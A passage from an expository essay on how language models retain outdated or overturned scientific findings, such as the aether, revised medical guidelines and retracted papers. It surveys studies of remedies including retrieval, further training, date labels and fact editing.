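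An answer can still be written in an old style without reaching an old conclusion. One answer from the most heavily trained version attributes the Sun's yearly path through the zodiac to "the motion of the earth", in prose that could pass for an old translation. Similarly, a Victorian tone in one of talkie's answers does not by itself show that the physics is Victorian.

### Inference or memory

When a modern model accepts relativity after reading about the 1887 experiment, it may be recalling a conclusion it has read many times rather than using the evidence. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment that separates these two possibilities for the aether. The researchers gave an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival explanations and asked which one was a reinterpretation of the existing physics, so guessing would score 50%. In one pair,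 the correct answer was relativity and the rival was Lorentz's aether. In a second version, they replaced all the names with neutral ones, and in a third they also removed the figures for how well each explanation fitted the data.

| Pair of explanations | With names | Names replaced | Fit figures removed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dark energy or grey dust (why distant supernovae look faint) | 67% | 42% | 50% |
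| Quasicrystals or twinned ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Without the names, the model did no better than chance overall. Relativity was the exception, which the researchers attributed to its algebra, since the factor 1/√(1 − v²) is recognisable whichever letters are used. With only twelve attempts per case, the individual percentages are rough, but the result makes the aether a poor subject for testing inference in a modern model, because the story is too familiar from training for a tester to disguise.

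Testing models on papers published after their cutoff avoids this problem. *InquiTree* (2026) tests AI agents on research problems taken from 30 scientific papers, and every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on the papers from after its cutoff. Recall of the older papers probably explains part of the gap, but some of the cutoffs are estimates, and the newer papers may be harder.

A simpler check with a vintage model is to change only the evidence. Half the prompts could report that Michelson and Morley found no shift in the fringes, and the other half that they found the full 0.4 of a fringe that an aether at rest would produce. A model that reasons from the result should predict an aether wind only in the second case. If its answers defend the aether equally often and in the same terms in both cases, the result has had no effect on them. Some prompts should also report an irrelevant finding,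 such as the boiling point of an oil, in case talkie changes its answer whenever a user seems to disagree.

### Worlds with other laws

Researchers can also test models on invented physics, so that no book contains the answer. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends artificial worlds with hidden laws alongside tests like Hassabis's. If AI systems could find simple theories in such worlds, or rediscover old ones, but found no comparable new theories about the real world, the remaining laws of physics might just be too complicated or too hard to test. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, has built Albert, a system in which a language model uses simulated instruments to explore a universe with different laws.

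A model can fail to find the law behind its data even when it has plenty of data. Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of many imaginary planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. According to 张, the model arrived at a different wrong law of gravity for each system.

Chat models do somewhat better when the prompt lays out the unfamiliar physics, but they keep reverting to what they learned in training. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all strong models in the first half of 2026, together passed 6 of 15 trials in a world where force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration, and 6 of 15 in one that follows Aristotle's mechanics. They passed none in a third world, which changed laws in four areas of physics. There they almost always got the direction of a change right but often got its size wrong, because they slipped back into ordinary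 formulas partway through a calculation. When they reviewed their own work, they missed the mistake in at least two thirds of the trials that contained one.

Talkie might likewise repeat evidence about the aether without applying it to other questions. If a prompt says that light has the same speed for everyone, Talkie might repeat this when asked, but it could still answer 187,000 miles per second when asked how fast light reaches someone rushing towards a lamp.

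## Overturned findings in current models and ways to correct them

If asked what carries light through empty space, a current chat model will answer that light needs no medium, and will probably add that physicists once believed in one. It was trained on next-word prediction, as talkie was, but its corpus includes another hundred years of text.

Nearly all of that later text agrees that physicists gave up the aether. Textbooks, encyclopedias and popular histories say so outright, and authors usually describe the 1887 experiment to explain why. A correction has to be explicit and frequent to change a model's answers, and few scientific corrections have appeared in print as often as this one.

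A correction made two years ago has much less support in a model's training text than an older one. Suppose a field repeats one claim for thirty years and then reverses it, while its output of text grows by 4% a year. Even if every later text gives the new view, that view would appear in only about a tenth of the relevant text when a model is trained two years after the reversal. It would take about thirteen years to reach half.

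*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested 12 models on old and recent reversals in medicine. For example, doctors used to prescribe beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally, but guidelines have since withdrawn or narrowed that advice. All 12 models scored at or near the maximum on 33 reversals that had happened years before their training. On recent reversals, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87%, GPT-4o 76% and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters 61%. The gap between old and recent reversals was statistically significant for 10 of the 12 models, but the two sets contained different questions, so the recent ones may also have been harder.

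### Medical conclusions that changed

Medicine is a convenient field for such tests because its organisations publish dated conclusions and revise them. Cochrane, an international network of researchers, produces systematic reviews, which collect and weigh all the studies on a question. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, turned the abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2000 to early 2024 into 16,501 questions. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the topics more than once and changed its verdict on 512, which make up a dataset called MedChangeQA. In 2011, for instance, Cochrane reviewers found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they thought the antibiotics might help a little.

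Eight models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, labeled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence, without looking anything up. Their answers matched the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the 512 questions.

Guessing at random among the three verdicts would match the old one a third of the time, and always answering "not enough information" would match it 46% of the time, because that was the most common old verdict. The models' scores on the latest verdicts were also close to guessing. The test therefore shows that the models knew little about these questions, and gives only weak evidence that they preferred the older conclusions.

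Vladika and colleagues found better evidence in the public training corpus of OLMo 2, one of the models they tested, where the titles of older reviews appear more often than those of newer ones. Average scores on the full set of questions were also lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) separates outdated answers from guesses. The researchers found 721 differences between newer and older versions of clinical guidelines, and wrote a multiple-choice question about each. One option followed the current guideline, one followed the old version, two were plausible but wrong under both, and the last was "I don't know".

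| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | Either of the other two wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 58.2% | 22.7% | 18.8% |
| MedGemma, 4 billion parameters | 60.1% | 25.0% | 14.8% |

(The remaining answers were "I don't know" or unusable.)

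GPT-5 chose the outdated advice about five times as often as the other two wrong options together. If its mistakes had been random, it would have chosen those two twice as often as the outdated one. So when GPT-5 is wrong about a guideline, it usually gives advice that used to be right.

Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at any model's cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text.

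The models were even worse at saying what the older guidelines had recommended. When a question named the year of the old version, they were 25% to 54% as accurate as they had been on current advice. Guan and colleagues also asked five models whether they agreed with the old and new recommendations as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 had learned both recommendations, but it switched from the old one to the new one at the right time in fewer than 4% of cases.

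### Retracted papers

A journal that retracts a paper usually leaves the text online and publishes a separate notice, so training data can include the paper but not the notice. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers used for training, contains about 12,200 papers that journals later retracted. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. Not all of the retracted papers are false, since journals also retract papers for plagiarism or duplicate publication.

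In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three models on 161 retractions they should have had a good chance of learning about. The papers had attracted a lot of attention online, and journals had retracted them all before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. Thelwall gave each model the title and abstract of each paper, without web access, and asked whether the paper had been retracted. GPT-OSS 120B wrongly answered no for 82% of them, Gemma 3 for 84% and DeepSeek R1 for 88%.

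The models had learned something about retractions, because all three correctly identified the same 14 retracted papers, and chance would have produced at most about one such agreement. But they often justified a "no" by pointing out that the abstract didn't mention a retraction, so they may not have used what they had learned. In a comparison set of other papers, the models gave only 55 false alarms in about 49,000 usable answers.

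Web access does not guarantee a warning either. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025. They gave each tool five tasks for each of 15 retracted papers, from giving an overview of the topic to stating the reason for the retraction. ChatGPT 5 did best, completing all five tasks correctly for 8 of the papers. Three tools designed for research did not do so for any of the papers.

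Some figures on this subject make models look worse than they are. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, report that ChatGPT-4o used retracted papers in 74 of 93 answers about stem cells. But each question described a retracted paper's conclusion and asked which study had reached it, so naming that paper was correct. ChatGPT's mistake was that it left out the retraction in more than a third of the 74 answers.

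A model's reviews can pass the problem on to readers. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT-4o mini wrote 6,510 quality assessments of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers. None mentioned a retraction or any concern about reliability.

### Retrieving newer documents

The most common remedy is retrieval. A program searches the web or a database and adds what it finds to the prompt, so the model can use a newer document without any change to its parameters.

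Search works very well on simple facts. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest cutoff reported for any of the models they tested. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of three OpenAI models released in 2026, answered 23.3% of the open questions correctly without search. With search, it got 93.5% right, excluding the questions it declined to answer.

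Many of the remaining errors came from shallow reading. In just over half of its searches, Luna used only the short extracts on the results page, without opening any pages. In one case, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over as head of PayPal, it said that Alex Chriss still held the job, citing an old article on the company's website. In a controlled test with seven model set-ups, 6.4% of answers were outdated when the model had opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened.

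A model can also override a document it has been given. Walters and colleagues put a footballer's current Wikipedia page into the prompt, and the small model Qwen3-8B still endorsed the player's old club in 8 of 49 cases. They then looked at which club each layer of the model favoured, using prompts that also contained a line naming the old club. In the failures, the page still influenced the model's computation, as the new club was ahead at first in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it just before the output.

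How often a model keeps its own answer over a document's depends heavily on the document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two earlier studies. In one, researchers replaced a name in a passage, and the models kept their own answer 47% of the time. In the other, researchers wrote a fluent passage supporting the new answer, and the models followed it 96% of the time.

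Current models usually rely on a document too much rather than too little. Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 one outdated document for each medical question that it had answered correctly on its own, and it switched to a wrong answer in 74 of 83 cases. When the prompt didn't tell them to follow the document, a Llama model gave up 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model gave up 37%. When it did, these figures rose to 66% and 75%. Four open models followed current documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they were following almost any document they received rather than distinguishing valid ones from outdated ones.

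Searches often return old and new documents together. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini scored 70.8% when it had only the correct documents and 64.6% when the researchers added outdated ones. Guan and colleagues tried two research tools that search the medical literature. One raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines by 5.6 points and the other lowered it by 3.2. In one failure, the search found the right guideline but also returned results that contradicted it.

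Even with the right document, a model may apply only part of the change. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions. For each revision, they provided the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, then asked for updated advice. Another model judged the answers.

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Applied the change in full |
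|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| MedGemma, 27 billion parameters | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of any newer model. The gap between recognising a change and applying it was widest where a new recommendation had completely replaced an old one. Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% of these replacements but fully applied only 41.1%.

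Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers kept the old advice, but many of the others were incomplete because they left out a condition, such as which patients the new advice covers. Two doctors reviewed 300 answers, found 144 incomplete and judged 61 of those clinically wrong. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced the share of outdated answers to 4.3% but had no clear effect on how often it applied a change in full.

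Retrieval for a vintage model would mean putting a relativity textbook into the prompt, and the model would then have to apply it. Guideline revisions are much simpler than relativity, but even GPT-5.6 Sol fails to apply more than a fifth of them in full.

### Further training on newer text

Developers can instead continue next-word training on recent text, which changes the model's parameters. The model can then answer without a search, and one round of training can update many subjects at once. Fine-tuning has moved a model's default answers to a later year, and training on thousands of synthetic documents has made models accept new claims.

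The main danger of training a model on new text is that it can forget other facts, because the same parameters store many of them. Developers usually guard against this by mixing some of the old text into the new, but the old text also contains the superseded claim.

An invented example shows the conflict. Suppose 81% of the old passages about light favour the aether and 5% of the new ones do. If old passages make up a share r of the mixture, a model that matches the mixture's frequencies will give the aether a probability of

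p = 0.81r + 0.05(1 − r).

The figure is about 13% when one passage in ten is old and 43% when half are. Developers could avoid the problem by leaving old passages about light out of the mixture, but they would first have to know which subjects had changed.

Further training on a field's literature does not by itself make a model more current, because most of that literature is old. Google made MedGemma by training Gemma 3 further on medical material. In the test by Guan and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma chose current advice 1.9 points more often than the Gemma model of the same size, and outdated advice 2.3 points more often. It had learned more about both versions of the guidelines. Similarly, two of the models that Vladika and colleagues tested had been trained further on biomedical papers, and they matched outdated verdicts about as often as the general models did.

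Few good experiments have tested whether continued training on text about overturned findings corrects a model. A useful one would train a model further on text about known reversals, then test it on those reversals and their consequences, and on unrelated subjects to see whether the training had made it worse at them.

### Dates and expiry dates

Another approach is to put a date in front of each training passage, so that the model learns which claims belong to which years. A user can then ask for the answer as of a particular year, and a program can add today's date to questions that don't mention one. In 2022 Bhuwan Dhingra and colleagues trained models on news articles prefixed with the year. The models memorized facts from those years better than models trained without dates, and were easier to update when new articles came out.

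Dates help most when the model has already learned the newer fact. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested four base models with up to 8 billion parameters on 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new head of state or football coach. In some cases a model could produce the newer name but assigned the older one a higher probability. Adding a date to the question corrected 61% to 81% of these cases. They were a minority, however, and in Llama 3.1 they made up only about an eighth of all the cases in which the older name was more probable. In most of the others, the model had probably not learned the newer name well enough.

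The larger problem is that a text's date shows when it was written, not how long its claims remained valid. For each of 50 reversals, Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document and changed only the date of the question, so that the advice was still in force on some dates but not on others. Changing the date had little effect on the models' answers. When the prompt stated when the advice had stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched answers correctly in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

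A label marking the correction has a similar effect. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* describes a test in which five models saw the original and corrected versions of 59 passages of EU law and had to choose which applied. Without labels, they chose correctly 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each version was dated and the corrected one was labelled as a correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time.

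The blogger aarontay found in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* that the academic search tool Undermind could warn about a retracted study if the title in its records included the word "RETRACTED", but missed the retraction otherwise. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends that systems with a long-term memory mark superseded facts as inactive and record when they were valid.

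In these experiments the labels were in the prompt, and nobody seems to have tested expiry labels in pretraining. Expiry labels suit laws, guidelines and retracted papers, because an institution announces when those change, but no institution ever withdrew the aether. A librarian in 1930 could have labelled Larmor's *Britannica* article with its date, 1911, but would have found it much harder to say what year the article stopped being right.

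### Editing a stored fact

Researchers can also change a single fact in a model's parameters without further training on text. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a well-known method in 2022. Part of each layer multiplies a list of numbers k, which represents the subject of a sentence, by a table of weights W. The product Wk carries some of what the model has stored about that subject. To edit a fact, researchers calculate the product v* that would lead to the new answer, and then change the weights. In a simplified form,

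W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ / (k* · k*),

where k* is the list for the subject they want to edit, and k*ᵀ is the same list written as a row. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. For any other list k, the product changes by

(v* − Wk*) × (k* · k) / (k* · k*),

which is close to zero if the two subjects have little in common. The edit can therefore replace PayPal's chief executive while leaving other companies alone.

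Even this kind of edit has limits. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) cites two studies that found models often don't use an edited fact when a question takes several steps to answer. An edited model might name PayPal's new chief executive when asked directly, but still answer about the old one when asked which company PayPal's chief executive used to run. A few more edits could fix this, because a change of chief executive affects a limited number of other facts.

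A change of theory affects far more claims. Someone who gives up the simple aether theory for relativity also has to change what she says about whether distant events are simultaneous, how long a moving rod is, and why a fast electron is harder to accelerate. If she started from Lorentz's completed theory, she would mainly have to change her explanations. Editing the sentence "Light travels through the aether" would change almost none of this, because sentences about clocks, rods and electrons have different lists k. That difference keeps an edit from altering unrelated facts, but it would also leave the rest of the old theory in place.

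The model's answers would then contradict each other. Suppose Ben flies past Anna at half the speed of light, and a lamp flashes at the moment they meet. An edited model's answers might give light the same speed for both of them but still rely on a single shared time. After one microsecond, the light should then form a sphere with a radius of 300 metres around Anna. It should also form one around Ben, who is 150 metres away from her by then, but one flash can't form a sphere with two centres. Relativity avoids this contradiction because Anna and Ben disagree about which points the light reaches at the same moment. The correction therefore has to remove the old idea of simultaneity as well as the aether.

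An editor could try to change each of these statements separately, but would first have to work out all the consequences of the new theory. A textbook on relativity already contains many of them, with the reasoning that connects them. Further training on text is therefore a better choice than editing when a theory changes, even though it is slower and less precise. In experiments with implanted beliefs, training on documents also worked better than editing parameters.

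### When the consensus is wrong

Most of these remedies are meant to make a model prefer newer claims, which aren't always better. In 1926 such a model would have favoured Dayton Miller's aether wind, announced the year before, over relativity. A developer could instead train a model to defer to expert consensus. That model would have been right about Miller, but in 1905 it would have rated Einstein's new paper as probably wrong.

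A model that defers to scientific consensus would do well on most tests. If two out of every hundred papers that contradict a consensus turn out to be right, a model that rejects all hundred will be correct 98% of the time but miss both discoveries. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have no reason to change the model.

Nobody seems to have measured whether training a model to defer to consensus makes it resist correct new findings. The closest evidence concerns models that keep their own answer when a document contradicts it. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) summarises earlier work in which large models sometimes did this, and treats post-training's role in the behaviour as a hypothesis. There is at least as much evidence that models accept new claims too easily. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, the researchers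 added updates that each named the question it was meant to answer, and the model adopted false updates almost as readily as true ones.

None of this shows how a model would treat a single correct paper that most specialists rejected. Ahmed and colleagues took their current documents from official sources, and clinical guidelines are statements of consensus. A better test would use papers published after a model's cutoff that contradicted the accepted view at the time. Some should be papers that specialists later accepted, and others should be like Miller's. A good model would give higher odds to the first group rather than believing or rejecting every paper.

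### Text written by models

Future models will learn partly from text that earlier models wrote. If the earlier models repeated a superseded claim, their text could keep it in circulation after human authors had dropped it.

A simple calculation shows how much this might matter. Suppose each new model learns only from recent text, of which the previous model wrote a share a. Human authors make the old claim with probability h, and the previous model made it with probability pₜ. If the new model matches the frequencies in its training text, then

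pₜ₊₁ = a × pₜ + (1 − a) × h.

Text written by models delays the shift away from the old claim but doesn't prevent it, because the distance between the model's answers and human opinion shrinks by the factor a with each new model. If the first model makes the old claim 81% of the time and human authors make it 5% of the time, and models write half of the text, the next three models will make it about 43%, 24% and 15% of the time.

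At a low temperature, models give the more common answer even more often than it appears in their training text, which can change the outcome. If they wrote 90% of the text at a temperature of 0.5, the old claim would not fade, and would settle at about 89%. If they wrote half of the text, it would still die out. Developers can also filter their training text, and models that search the web may spread corrections faster than human authors do, so in practice models could either slow or speed the old claim's decline.

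*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* describes this feedback as a plausible consequence of uncorrected text but did not measure it. It did find that human authors keep citing withdrawn work. In a random sample of 397 retracted papers, 53% were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction. To test whether models make this better or worse, researchers could take a guideline that changed on a known date, collect web pages from the following year, and compare how often human authors and models still gave the old advice.
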